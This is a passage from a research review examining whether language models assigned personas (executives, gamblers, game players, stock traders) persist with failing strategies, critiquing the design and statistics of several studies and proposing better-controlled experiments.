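Some of the other pressures in the story are less likely explanations. The executive's job was already at risk in the first study, and o4-mini still cut the failing division's funding. The wording may matter more. According to Barkett and colleagues, the prompt asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs, so it may have named the very bias under test. Bose found that naming an experiment can change a model's behaviour. When five scripted participants gave a wrong answer to an easy question, gpt-oss-120B never went along with them if the prompt described a routine task, but did so in 83.3% of trials if the prompt named Solomon Asch's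 conformity experiment. However, the same model showed no sunk-cost effect even when the prompt named the sunk-cost experiment, so the wording is only a possible explanation.

An assigned identity can outweigh payoffs in some models. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) had four small open-weight models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 scenarios about environmental policy. The study varied whether each agent received a description of its identity and motives, and whether it saw a full table of payoffs. In 12 scenarios, the payoffs favoured a polluting outcome, meaning that no player could gain by changing only its own choice.

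Agents given identity descriptions almost never reached this outcome, even when they were shown the payoffs. The two Qwen models reached it in 65–90% of runs when they were shown the payoffs without the descriptions. The Llama and Mistral models didn't reach it under any condition, so the persona alone can't explain their failure to follow the payoffs.

These results make it plausible that twenty years of championing a division could influence a model separately from the stock options. They don't show this for o4-mini, and the games lasted one round, so no agent had a failing plan to abandon. The descriptions also included each role's motives, so even this experiment didn't fully separate an agent's identity from its goals.

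### Related tests on other models

Later studies of other models used simpler tasks than the executive's life story, and most agree with the first Barkett study. Besides the null result for gpt-oss-120B, Bose cites a study in which Pagliaro found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in all eight models tested.

A model can become more likely to choose differently even when its choices don't change. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on a classic sunk-cost problem, with and without a prior investment. Jev rejected the new investment in all 2,000 responses, but the prior investment raised the average probability it gave to investing from 1.00% to between 5.92% and 7.12%, depending on the order of the answer options. In an edited version of the problem, the probability rose from zero to just over 9%. A shift of this size doesn't change the decision when the prospects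 are hopeless, but it might when the options are closely matched.

Models also differ widely in how long they persist. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapted a task psychologists use to study people who stick with goals they should abandon. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people did, while other models ranged from one extreme to the other. A result from o4-mini alone, a model from April 2025, is therefore a poor guide to how other models would act as the same executive.

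### A better controlled version

The most useful change would be to vary the executive's history and pay separately. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Executive's history | Stock options depend on | If pay drives the choice | If identity drives the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championed the declining division | Declining division | Favours the declining division | Favours the declining division |
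| Championed the declining division | Competing division | Favours the competing division | Favours the declining division |
| Championed neither | Declining division | Favours the declining division | Follows the prospects |
| Championed neither | Whole company | Follows the prospects | Follows the prospects |

Barkett and colleagues tested only the combination in the first row, where the two explanations predict the same thing. Testing the combination in the second row would distinguish them most clearly. If both are partly true, which is possible, the allocation in that test should fall between the two predictions.

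Each combination would need runs where the championed division is recovering and runs where it is declining. The experiment would also need a baseline with no persona and a control biography of similar length, unrelated to either division. To meet the objection that Armstrong and colleagues raised against Staw, the prompt should state the expected return on new money in each division, so that the company has a best choice. Swapping the divisions' names and rewording the story would show whether the result depends on one text.

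The experiment should also vary who is responsible for the original decision. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes the same bad decision as either the model's own or someone else's and asks how strongly the model intends to change it. A better test would have the model make the first investment itself and then decide again over several rounds, each time seeing new results and estimating each division's prospects. If the model playing the executive lowers its estimates for the failing division as losses grow but keeps funding it, and the executive's pay gives no reason to do so, the persona has affected the decision and not just the forecast.

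## Gamblers and game players who see the result of every round

Unlike the finance executive, who made a single decision and never saw its result, a gambler sees the result of each bet before deciding whether to place another. In a slot-machine experiment from March 2026, GPT-4.1 played a rich, a middle-income and a poor gambler, and the poor one almost never chose to stop. The experimenter concluded that the persona had fixed the model's beliefs at the start and that the results barely changed them. The poor gambler did cling to a failing strategy on at least one machine, but the evidence that its beliefs were rigid is much weaker.

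### Three gamblers at three machines

The rich persona started with $10,000, the middle one with $500, and the poor one with $50 and an explicit goal of survival. A content filter blocked a fourth persona, an explorer who would have tested the machines systematically. The other three each played three machines. A fair machine paid out half the time and a biased one 35% of the time. On a "streak" machine, the chance of winning started at 40% and rose with each run of losses to as much as 80%. In every round the model either bet or stopped, and reported scores for risk, confidence and the machine's fairness. Fifty sessions for each of the nine combinations of persona and machine produced 6,950 recorded decisions.

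| Persona | Mean rounds per session | Decisions | Bets | Mean stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1.1 | 166 | 16 | 17.5 |
| Middle | 7.8 | 1,175 | 1,026 | 40.2 |
| Poor | 37.4 | 5,609 | 5,604 | 63.4 |

A round in which the model stops still counts, so the rich persona's average of 1.1 rounds amounts to only 16 bets in 150 sessions. The poor persona seems to have chosen to stop in only five of its 150 sessions. The others must have ended because the money ran out or because they reached 50 rounds, so its average of 37.4 rounds partly measures how long $50 lasts.

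The rich gambler nearly always stops and the poor one nearly always bets, so results can have little effect on what either does. Both patterns look like action collapse. Only the middle persona regularly played for a while and then left.

### Where long play was a mistake

A winning bet earns as much as the stake and a losing one forfeits it. If p is the chance of winning, the expected profit on each dollar is

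p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

| Machine | Chance of winning | Expected profit per dollar bet |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 35% | −$0.30 |
| Fair | 50% | $0 |
| Streak, at the start | 40% | −$0.20 |
| Streak, at its most generous | 80% | +$0.60 |

Playing for long on the biased machine was clearly a mistake. The poor persona's average bet was $6.74, which loses about $2 a round on average on that machine. It played longer than the other two personas on all three machines, and its total number of rounds lets us calculate a minimum average length for its sessions on the biased one. Even if all 100 of its sessions on the other machines had run to 50 rounds, 609 rounds would be left for the 50 sessions on the biased machine, or about 12 each. Twelve rounds would lose about half of the $50. The true average is probably higher, and a short session there may only mean that the persona went broke sooner.

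The persona's own aims do not justify making small bets over many rounds. A person with $50 who urgently needs $100 might sensibly take a bet that loses money on average, but the best plan on the biased machine is to stake the whole $50 at once, which succeeds 35% of the time. Betting $5 at a time until the balance reaches either $100 or nothing succeeds only about 0.2% of the time, because the machine's advantage adds up over repeated bets. If survival means keeping the $50, the best plan is not to play. Making small bets over many rounds therefore meets the definition of clinging once the persona has seen enough results to suspect that the machine is biased.

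On the fair machine, long play costs nothing on average, so an agent that cares only about average profit has no reason to prefer stopping. An agent trying not to go broke does have a reason, because if it starts with $50 and bets $5 a round, it has about a 16% chance of losing everything within 50 rounds.

The streak machine becomes favourable after three losses in a row, which is exactly when a losing gambler might be expected to give up. Leaving at that point would be the mistake. But equal bets in every round still lose money overall. Take the most generous schedule that fits the description, with a 50% chance after one or two losses, 80% from the third loss on, and a return to 40% after each win. The average number of bets per win is then

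1 + 0.6 + (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.8 ≈ 2.09

That is a win rate of about 48%, or an average loss of about 4 cents per dollar bet. To profit, a player has to bet little at first and much more after three losses. The poor persona played long enough to reach the favourable rounds but didn't raise its bets for them, since it bet about the same amount regardless of recent results.

### How rigid were the beliefs?

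The main evidence for rigid belief is the poor persona's correlation of 0.032 between round number and stated risk, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The persona's risk score settled at about 65 within five rounds and stayed there. The experimenter argued that a rational learner would have kept revising its estimate, especially on a machine that loses 65% of the time.

A rational learner's score might have stayed flat too. The correlation pools three machines, and a good learner's risk score should rise on the biased machine and perhaps fall on the fair one, so the two trends could cancel out. Late rounds also come only from sessions in which the gambler still had money, and those gamblers were luckier than average. It is also unclear what the score measures, since a bet of $7 from a balance of $50 is risky whether or not the machine is fair.

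Each round also gave only weak evidence of whether the machine was biased, so even a perfect Bayesian would change its mind slowly. Suppose a gambler begins with even odds that the machine is biased rather than fair. Each loss multiplies the odds of bias by 0.65/0.5, or 1.3, and each win multiplies them by 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. After 20 typical rounds on the biased machine, with 7 wins and 13 losses, the gambler should be only 71% sure of the bias, and after 40 such rounds, 86% sure.

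The model also showed signs of learning. It gave the fair machine a mean fairness score of 60.0 and the biased one 54.3. It called the fair machine "likely fair" in 28% of its judgements, but it called the biased machine "likely biased" in only 2% and was nearly always uncertain about it. The model distinguished the two machines poorly, but unless the prompts hinted at which was which, it could only have done so from the results.

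The middle persona's risk scores changed more, and had a correlation of 0.32 with the round number. The study's separate averages for betting and stopping imply that this persona's score was at least about 58 when it stopped, compared with about 38 when it bet. The poor persona reported an average of 63 and kept betting. So at similar levels of stated risk, the same model usually stopped as the middle persona but continued as the poor one. This suggests that the persona changed how the model acted on its belief about risk, or the aims behind those actions, at least as much as it changed the belief. Asking for the probability of winning the next bet would have tested this far better than asking for a general risk score.

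### What a gambler without a persona does

This experiment changed wealth, goal and identity together. The starting balances differed by a factor of 200, and GPT-4.1 with $50 and no biography might also have played for a long time. The experiment didn't include that condition, so nobody can calculate a difference in differences or say how many of the 37.4 rounds were due to the persona.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest equivalent. Six models without personas started with $100 at a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, for an expected loss of 10 cents per dollar bet. When GPT-4.1-mini could choose the size of its bets, it played 7.6 rounds on average and went bankrupt in 6.3% of games. The average is close to the middle gambler's 7.8 rounds, but the model, the machine and the balance all differ,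 so the match may be a coincidence.

Their results suggest that the poor persona's effect could come from its goal. In a second task, the models chose each round between leaving and three gambles that all lost money on average. Some prompts told the model to set its own target, and this alone raised the bankruptcy rate across the six models from about 19% to about 36%. For GPT-4.1-mini, it rose from 5.9% to 33.2%, though many GPT replies hit the length limit before stating a decision, so the direction of that change is more reliable than its size. The target also didn't work as an exit rule, since GPT-4.1-mini raised it during play in 51.6% of games with the goal prompt, compared with 2.1% of games without the prompt. None of these prompts assigned a character, so a persona that includes a goal could produce the same effect through the goal.

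Letting the model change its bet between rounds also made bankruptcy much more likely. Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it picked a stake once and kept it, and in 85% when it could pick a new stake every round under the same limit. With the fixed stake, it usually stopped at its first loss. Comparisons of personas in a gambling task therefore need to use the same betting rules for every persona.

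Results from *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a board-game benchmark, also suggest that goals matter. It put models in set positions of Ludo, a dice race in which players can capture each other's pieces, and compared instructions about temperament with a neutral prompt. Most had weak effects. The "greedy" persona had the strongest, probably because it named a concrete aim, to advance towards home. Telling Claude Haiku to play safely backfired. When it could have moved to safety, it captured instead 88% of the time, up from 66%. These are single decisions, so they don't test persistence, but they are a reason not to assume that a "cautious" agent will quit early.

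In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined a neutral baseline with feedback after every choice. They used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but carry penalties that make them lose money in the long run. The other two pay $50 a draw and make money overall. A good learner is tempted by the first pair initially, then moves to the second. Before the game, each of four small models wrote a scene that evoked an emotion such as anger, and the scene stayed in the conversation. The neutral runs used the same schedule of wins and penalties.

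On average, the emotions made no significant difference to how the models learned. Anger made the agent less sensitive to penalties and sometimes led it to settle on a few decks early, but only in some combinations of model and agent design. One would expect this pattern from clinging, but a mood from one imagined scene is a weaker treatment than a character that the prompt describes at length.

### Twenty characters in a game of trust

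Clinging to a failing strategy is harder to recognize in a repeated game with another agent than at a slot machine, because staying with a plan also affects what the other agent does next. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), agents with personas played 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini. In each round, the two players chatted in European Portuguese and then simultaneously chose to split or steal. If both split, each got 3 points. If only one stole, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. If both stole, each got 1.

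An agent that plans to split every time earns nothing over 15 rounds against a partner who always steals, while stealing back would earn 15 points. But splitting once after a theft earns only one point less than stealing if the partner steals again, and mutual splitting, if it resumes, earns two points more per round than mutual stealing. Forgiving one theft can therefore be sound, and only continuing to split after repeated thefts would count as clinging.

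The 20 personas had names, ages and short backgrounds. For example, Beatriz believes the best in people, Tomás thinks people are nice only when they want something, and Hugo retaliates if betrayed. Four open models (Ministral 3 3B, phi4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 e4b) each played every persona at two settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, for a total of 160 sessions.

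Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Behavior depended heavily on the model. Ministral and phi4 split in every round of most sessions, so with those models the cynics mostly played like the idealists. The Gemma models varied more. Across all four models, personas the researchers classed as prosocial or principled cooperated most consistently. The "analytical" group stole most often from a partner who was splitting, but it had only two characters and 16 sessions.

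### After the opponent steals

Leon and colleagues define the right measures for whether an agent changes its play after being exploited. Retaliation is the share of an opponent's thefts that the agent answers by stealing in the next round, and forgiveness is the share it answers by splitting. However, they treat both measures as undefined for any agent that never changed its action. That excludes the most important case, an agent that splits in all 15 rounds while its partner keeps stealing, even though the formula gives that agent a retaliation rate of zero.

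The discussion relies instead on labels for each session's overall strategy, which suggest that some agents did react. At the lower temperature, Gemma 3 often matched "win-stay, lose-shift" (repeating a choice after the partner splits and changing it after the partner steals) or "grim trigger" (stealing for the rest of the game after one theft). At the higher temperature, it moved towards tit for tat, or copying the partner's last choice. All three strategies involve changing course after a bad result, and an agent playing grim trigger may even give up too soon.

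The grim-trigger label is less reliable than the others. The published rule requires the agent to split in the first round and, after at least one of its opponent's thefts, to steal in every remaining round. An opponent's theft in the last round meets the second condition automatically, because no rounds follow it. An agent that ignored several earlier thefts could therefore get the label, as long as it had stolen at least once itself.

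The Ministral and phi4 agents that always split may never have seen their strategy fail, since splitting works when the partner also splits, and thefts from a splitting agent were the rarest outcome in the study. The opponent's prompt was fixed but didn't specify when to steal, so each persona faced a different history, partly shaped by its own choices. Leon and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend opponents with set policies. They also had no condition without a persona. Some of their character descriptions also include the behavior being tested. Lúcia is described as still trusting people after clients have cheated her, so an agent playing her that forgives a thief is following its prompt.

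Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, offers clearer evidence of personas that keep cooperating while a partner exploits them. Llama-3.2-3B played 20-round games with the same payoffs under 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Types labelled "feeling" cooperated in 76.4% of rounds and "thinking" types in 21.7%. When idealistic feeling types met analytical thinking types, they kept cooperating and received the lowest payoff. The overall gap was modest, at 41.2 points a game for feeling types and 45.5 for thinking types, because feeling types did well with each other. Qiu treats the feeling trait as a preference for harmony over gain, so some of this persistence may serve the character's aims, which would not be true for an agent told to maximize its own points.

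A fixed opponent would make the test much cleaner. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) had an open-weight model play thirty rounds against opponents that each followed one of five set strategies, without telling it which. In one game the opponent always cooperated, and the model's probability of defecting rose sharply once its reasoning had concluded this. The same measurements could track a persona's belief and its choice separately. If an agent playing Beatriz concluded that her partner would steal every time but kept splitting, the persona would have changed how the agent acts on the evidence rather than how it interprets it.

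## Stock traders given a fixed temperament

Recorded stock prices work like a fixed opponent, because nothing an agent does can change them. Wang and colleagues built their trading benchmark, THEATRON, on Apple and Tesla prices from 102 trading days between January and May 2025. The same models traded with and without an assigned temperament, which provides the baseline that the slot-machine experiment lacked. One model playing an overconfident trader bought Tesla on every trading day in all five of its runs, although the price ended lower than it began.

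### How the trading task works

Each run covers one stock. Every day, the model receives the price, the change since the previous day, the news and any company filings, and answers BUY, HOLD or SELL. From the second day on, it also receives the return on the previous day's decision and the total return so far. It is not shown older decisions or any of its earlier reasoning, so it has to work out its view of the stock from scratch each day.

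The system prompt describes one of three traders. The overconfident one trusts its own signals and trades too much, the loss-averse one protects its capital and exits positions early, and the herding one follows the crowd. The baseline prompt just calls the model a stock trading agent and tells it to use only the information provided. The persona prompts seem to leave out that instruction, which is a small flaw in the comparison. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, running every combination of model, stock and persona five times.

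BUY is a one-day bet that the price will rise, SELL is a one-day bet that it will fall, and HOLD is no bet at all. Every bet ends the next day, so the trader never builds up a stock of shares. The formula is

daily return = position × ln(next day's price / today's price)

where the position is +1 for BUY, 0 for HOLD and −1 for SELL. The logarithm (ln) lets the daily returns add up correctly. For example, a stock that rises from $100 to $110 and falls back to $100 gives a buyer +9.5% and then −9.5%, which cancel out.

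For a trader who buys every day, the total depends only on the first and last prices, because the prices in between cancel out too. Apple fell 17.4% over the period, so buying every day gives ln(1 − 0.174), or about −19.1%. Gemini's overconfident trader averaged −19.0% on Apple because it bought nearly every day.

### The trader that only bought

Tesla's price fell from $379.28 to $346.46, which gives a return of −9.05% for buying every day. All five of Gemini's overconfident runs ended with exactly that return. The model bought after every rise and every fall, even though its sampling settings allowed its answers to vary.

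The persona stopped Gemini from ever betting against Tesla. Without it, Gemini sold on 53% of the Tesla days, bought on 24% and held on the rest, and it made an average of 23.0% on Tesla and 25.6% on Apple.

The baseline's profits are less reliable than its actions. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Jackson Wang, 2026) tested a simple rule for trading on company news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when each headline became available only after its publication time. THEATRON also assigns news to days, so its traders may have seen some headlines too early. We can be confident that the persona changed what Gemini did, but not about how much money it cost.

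The prompts state no goal, so we have to assume that the overconfident trader wants to make money. On that assumption, it seems to have been clinging to its strategy. It was supposed to act on its own reading of the market, and it's hard to see how a trader who was really reading 102 days of news and prices would never find a reason to stay out. A long-term investor, whose plan doesn't depend on the daily news, could reasonably buy throughout the same five-month fall. Five months of prices for one stock are weak evidence against the belief that shares will rise over decades. Jackson Wang found that even a year of daily returns usually leaves a strategy's quality very uncertain.

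Later tests support the view that Gemini's trades didn't respond to the evidence. From June to October 2025, Apple rose 30.5%, and Gemini with the overconfident persona again bought every day, for a return of about 26.6%. It also bought BioMarin, a biotechnology company, every day and lost 13.5%. Because it bought daily in both cases, the losses neither stopped the buying nor reinforced it. Wang and colleagues classify this as action collapse, with the persona reduced to buying.

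Models can also repeat actions without a persona. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a "frequency bias", in which some models pick the most common action in their context even when it earns little reward. This bias can't explain Gemini's 102 purchases, because each message showed only one past action. In an agent that sees its full trading record, it could make a collapsed persona even harder to change.

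### Two scores that can mislead

THEATRON's main score measures whether different personas produce different trading, and whether the same persona produces similar trading each time:

between/within ratio = average difference between runs with different personas / average difference between runs with the same persona

One measure of the difference between two runs is the share of days on which their actions differ. In a test of Gemini trading Tesla stock, with three wordings of each persona, two runs with the same persona and wording differed on 9.6% of days, and runs with different personas differed on 68.7%, a ratio of about 7. Wang and colleagues also calculate this ratio using the gap between the runs' cumulative returns.

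Action collapse raises the ratio, so a high ratio does not necessarily mean success. If a model always bought as one persona and always sold as another, runs with the same persona would never differ, and the ratio would be very large.

To detect this, the researchers also measure action entropy, which describes how evenly a trader spreads its decisions over the three actions:

entropy = −(sum over the actions of share × ln(share))

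The entropy of a trader's actions is 0 if it always does the same thing and about 1.10 if it uses each of three actions a third of the time. When trading Apple stock, Gemini had an entropy of 1.07 without a persona and about 0.01 as the overconfident trader. Over 20 combinations of model, stock and prompting method, the correlation between entropy and the ratio based on returns was −0.72, so the best-separated personas tended to be the most rigid.

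Entropy ignores the order of the actions. A trader that buys for 51 days and then sells for 51 gets the same score, 0.69, as one that chooses between the two by coin flip each day. The score doesn't show whether a trader changes its action for a good reason.

A persona can make a trader behave the same way in every run without locking it into a single action. In the second Apple period, Gemini's five runs with the herding persona were identical, yet the trader kept changing its action within them. It bought after a rise or sold after a fall on 95% of days, compared with 13.5% without a persona. Following the latest price isn't necessarily a good strategy, but this trader didn't cling to a losing direction.

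### The same persona, five different traders

GPT-5.4-mini failed in the opposite way. When it traded Apple stock with the overconfident persona, its final returns ranged from −27.3% to +11.7% across five runs with the same prompt, prices and news. The standard deviation was 15.4 points, compared with 5.9 without a persona. Wang and colleagues call this noisy policy switching. They suggest that the model reacts to each day's cues, or to the randomness in its own sampling, instead of keeping to a stable policy.

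The design probably makes this worse, because a model that sees only yesterday's action has no written plan to follow. An agent with a memory might be steadier, but it might also be more likely to keep a failing strategy, since Kumaran and colleagues found that a model changes its answer less often when it can see its earlier one.

The bets also magnify small differences between runs. If Apple moves 5% in a day, a run that bought and a run that sold end that day 10 points apart, so a few disagreements on volatile days could produce much of the 39-point range. Runs vary even without an assigned temperament. In Jackson Wang's benchmark, where agents could spread their money over up to ten stocks, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. A single run is therefore weak evidence of what a persona does.

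The overconfident persona changed behaviour in all four models, and all 24 comparisons between a persona's actions and the baseline showed statistically significant differences. But the same persona description made Gemini immovable and GPT-5.4-mini erratic, so a developer can't predict the effect from the wording alone.

### An instruction to misread the evidence

The overconfidence prompt describes a trader who will "interpret ambiguous signals as confirmation of your existing view". This is an explicit instruction to cling to a view, so a model that keeps a losing position may only be following it.

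However, the instruction doesn't fully explain Gemini's behaviour. It applies only to ambiguous signals, and a falling price with clearly bad news isn't ambiguous. It also doesn't specify what the existing view should be. An overconfident trader could equally be sure that Tesla will fall, and the baseline Gemini agent sold more often than it bought. Perhaps Gemini associates acting "decisively and aggressively" with buying, but the experiment doesn't test this.

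Wang and colleagues tried two rewordings of each persona, and the choice of persona changed behaviour more than the choice of wording in 15 of 16 comparisons. But both rewordings of the overconfident trader kept the instruction to treat unclear evidence as support, so isolating that instruction's effect would require testing the persona without it.

Some evidence suggests that a fixed temperament could have a large effect. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran simulated markets in which language models traded a share with a known fundamental value of 14. Price bubbles grew when prompts encouraged habits such as chasing recent price rises, and shrank when prompts discouraged those habits and pointed the traders towards fundamentals. The prompts didn't need to describe a personality to have this effect, so one line about how to reason may account for much of what looks like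 a temperament.

THEATRON asks the model for a rationale and a confidence figure every day, but Wang and colleagues score only the actions and returns. The confidence figures could help show whether the overconfident persona changed how Gemini read the evidence or only how it acted on it.

### What the loss-averse trader does after a loss

The result closest to the question concerns the loss-averse trader. The researchers measured how much more often the model held after a loss than after a gain, then compared that difference with and without the persona (a difference in differences). A positive number means the persona made the model more likely to hold after losses, relative to gains.

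| Model | Apple | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −61.9 points | +33.1 points |
| Qwen3-14B | −22.3 points | −27.7 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 points | +27.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −46.3 points | −25.7 points |

The figure was above zero in two of the eight conditions, and no effect was significant after correction for testing all eight. But five runs were too few for any effect to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even before correction. The test compares the observed average with the averages from all 32 ways of flipping the signs of the five differences. The observed pattern and the one with every sign reversed always count as extreme, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625.

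Five conditions reached that minimum, which means that all five differences had the same sign. The figures for these conditions were all negative, so the loss-averse persona consistently made holding after a loss less common relative to holding after a gain. More runs might well have made these effects significant.

The interpretation of these results depends on how the models understood HOLD. Under the scoring rules, holding after a loss is a cautious retreat, but the published prompts for the plain persona condition never explain this. A model could easily read HOLD in the ordinary sense of keeping what it owns, so that holding after a loss would mean keeping a losing position. According to the persona text, this trader holds losing trades "less comfortably than winning ones". On the ordinary reading, then, the five negative results fit the persona and show the opposite of clinging.

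Qwen3-14B's scores fit this reading. Wang and colleagues describe its loss-averse trader as collapsing towards HOLD, but their figures suggest SELL. Holding every day returns 0%, while selling every day returns about +19.2% on Apple and +9.1% on Tesla. The loss-averse trader averaged 19.3% and 8.3%, with little variety in its actions. In the later Apple period and on BioMarin, it sold on more than three quarters of days. It may have treated SELL as a way to exit the stock, although SELL was a bet that the price would fall.

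A cautious persona also can change little about a model that is already cautious. Without a persona, GPT-5.4-mini held on 90% of Apple days, and the loss-averse persona changed its actions far less than either of the other personas. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) reports a similar result in auctions, where models told to be risk-averse set nearly the same prices as models without that instruction.

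THEATRON's bets expire each day, so it can't test whether agents keep shares that have lost value, the most familiar form of holding on. Ouyang and Sui could test this because their traders kept shares from one period to the next. These traders had no assigned temperament and were told to maximize their earnings. They were more likely to sell when the price was above what they had paid than when it was below, even after the analysis allowed for their own price forecasts. Economists call this the disposition effect. Part of this pattern may have been sensible, because the analysis initially set each agent's purchase price at 14, so a "gain" at first meant only that the share was overpriced.

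### Worked examples, reasoning and fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to make the personas work better. The first was to add a worked example to the prompt. In the main version, yesterday's BUY has lost 1.21% and the news is mixed. The overconfident trader buys again, the loss-averse trader holds and the herding trader sells. The overconfident persona's example therefore shows a trader repeating a bet that has just lost. Gemini bought every day on both stocks, although the prompt included an instruction not to treat the example as a default.

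A different example changed this. When the example showed the overconfident trader selling on clearly bad news, the four models sold on between 15% and 41% of days. That range includes Gemini, so one example of a confident trader betting on a fall was enough to stop it from always buying. The published figures don't show whether the models sold on the right days or just copied the example more often.

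Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help Gemini, which still bought Tesla every day in every run. The instruction may be part of the reason, since it told the model to consider how its trading personality shaped its interpretation. That brings the persona into the reasoning, but the trader needs a check that is independent of it. Reasoning did make GPT-5.4-mini's overconfident runs on Apple more alike, cutting the standard deviation from 15.4 to 6.2 points. But their average return fell from −12.8% to −29.1%, well below the −19.2% from buying every day. GPT-5.4-mini lost money in these runs by changing direction at the wrong times.

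Finally, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, training it further on 2,202 individual decisions for which GPT-4.1-mini supplied the correct answers. The overconfident trader's decisions became more varied, with entropy rising from 0.26 to 0.58. The loss-averse trader now held every day, because 813 of the 816 training decisions for that persona were labelled HOLD. Each example was also a single decision, so the model couldn't learn how a character should respond when its own bets keep losing.

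### Stronger reminders, fixed settings and changing moods

If a persona causes rigid behaviour, repeating the persona should make the behaviour more rigid. *FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models and three trader personas over 200 simulated days. Some agents had the persona only in the system prompt, while others also read its core instruction every day. In a flat market with nothing to trade on, the daily reminder brought the cautious trader closer to its target share of cash in 17 of 18 models. It pushed the aggressive trader further from its target in 16 of 18. An unrelated text of the same length, tested on fewer models, didn't have these effects.

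Safder and colleagues conclude that a persona fades as market information builds up in the context. Their own description of the agents casts doubt on this, because each decision depends only on the fixed persona and the current day's observation. The gap between the two groups' losses in a simulated crash grew more than fourfold, but the researchers measured the largest loss so far, which can never shrink. Early differences between the portfolios could have widened even if the persona had not faded.

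Live trading data suggest that the settings around the model influence how trading agents behave. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,400 positions that user-configured agents had opened and closed. Agents set to follow price momentum and trade at the highest frequency held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of the liquidations, where the exchange closes a position because its losses have used up the collateral. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. How much the agents borrowed depended far more on the users' risk setting than on recent profits or losses. This resembles a fixed temperament that doesn't respond to results, though users chose the settings and the study had no neutral baseline.

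Explicit rules seem to work more predictably than traits. When Jackson Wang added one line asking for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, GPT-5.6 Luna reduced its share in stocks in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. The line specified what to do and when, which a model given only a trait like "loss-averse" has to work out for itself.

Models newer than those in THEATRON may also respond better to correction. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) examined decisions made after a risk control reduced or blocked a proposed trade. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut its average intended exposure from 1.28 to 0.80 in its next decision, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5 made smaller cuts. But a rejected order is a much clearer signal than a losing day. Part of the drop would also occur anyway, because the control applies when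 a proposal is unusually large, and the next one is likely to be more ordinary.

A trader's temperament can also depend on its results. *FinMem* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave an early trading agent a "self-adaptive" character that became cautious when its return over a short period, such as three days, fell below zero, and bold again when the return recovered. In a test on Tesla in the second half of 2022, this agent gained 54.7%, while a permanently bold one lost 19.4% and a permanently cautious one lost 12.5%. The test covered one stock in one falling market and did not include an agent without a temperament, so the size of the advantage means little. The switch was also automatic, whereas the simulated traders in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) decide for themselves whether to change their trading style.

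## Traders who may change their method every ten days

The traders in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* can abandon a losing method as well as a losing stock. Each agent follows one of two styles. A technical trader sees recent prices, trading volumes and moving averages, while a fundamental trader sees measures of each company's finances, such as debts and cash flow. Every ten trading days, the agent decides whether to keep its style or switch. In all four models tested, agents with a loss-averse persona scored higher on staying through falling returns than agents with the opposite persona. But the score doesn't count how often an agent stayed, so it is weaker evidence of clinging than it first appears.

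### One year, 32 agents

The researchers gave each agent a combination of four traits, each in a strong or a weak form:

- Loss aversion should make it keep its style after losses.
- Herding should draw it to the style that most agents use.
- Wealth differentiation should make it switch when the other style has earned more.
- Price misalignment should push it towards the fundamental style when prices seem out of line with what companies are worth.

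Each of the four traits has a strong and a weak form, and there are two starting styles, so covering every combination takes 2⁵ = 32 agents. For any one trait, the 16 agents with the strong form have the same mix of other traits and starting styles as the 16 with the weak form, so these other factors can't explain a difference between the groups.

All the agents began with equal wealth, half in cash and half split evenly among the stocks of five large American companies, and traded daily using prices from throughout 2024. At each review, an agent read its own recent profit or loss, the average profit of the opposite style and the number of agents following each style. The prompt included an instruction to maximize profit.

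This experiment suits the question better than most because the agent has a stated aim and one specific alternative, and it learns how that alternative has been doing. But ten days of profits are weak evidence about a trading method, so an agent could reasonably keep its method after one bad ten-day period.

### Which traits had an effect

For each trait, the researchers calculated a score meant to capture the expected behaviour and compared the two groups of 16 with a Mann–Whitney test. The test pairs every agent in one group with every agent in the other, 256 pairs in all, and counts how often the agent with the strong trait scores higher. If the trait made no difference, the count should be about 128. For loss aversion in GPT-4o-mini, it was 214.

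The table gives p-values, each the chance of a result at least this strong if the trait had no effect. For the last column, the researchers gave the agents no trait text and split them into groups at random.

| Trait | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o-mini, no traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.41 |
| Herding | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
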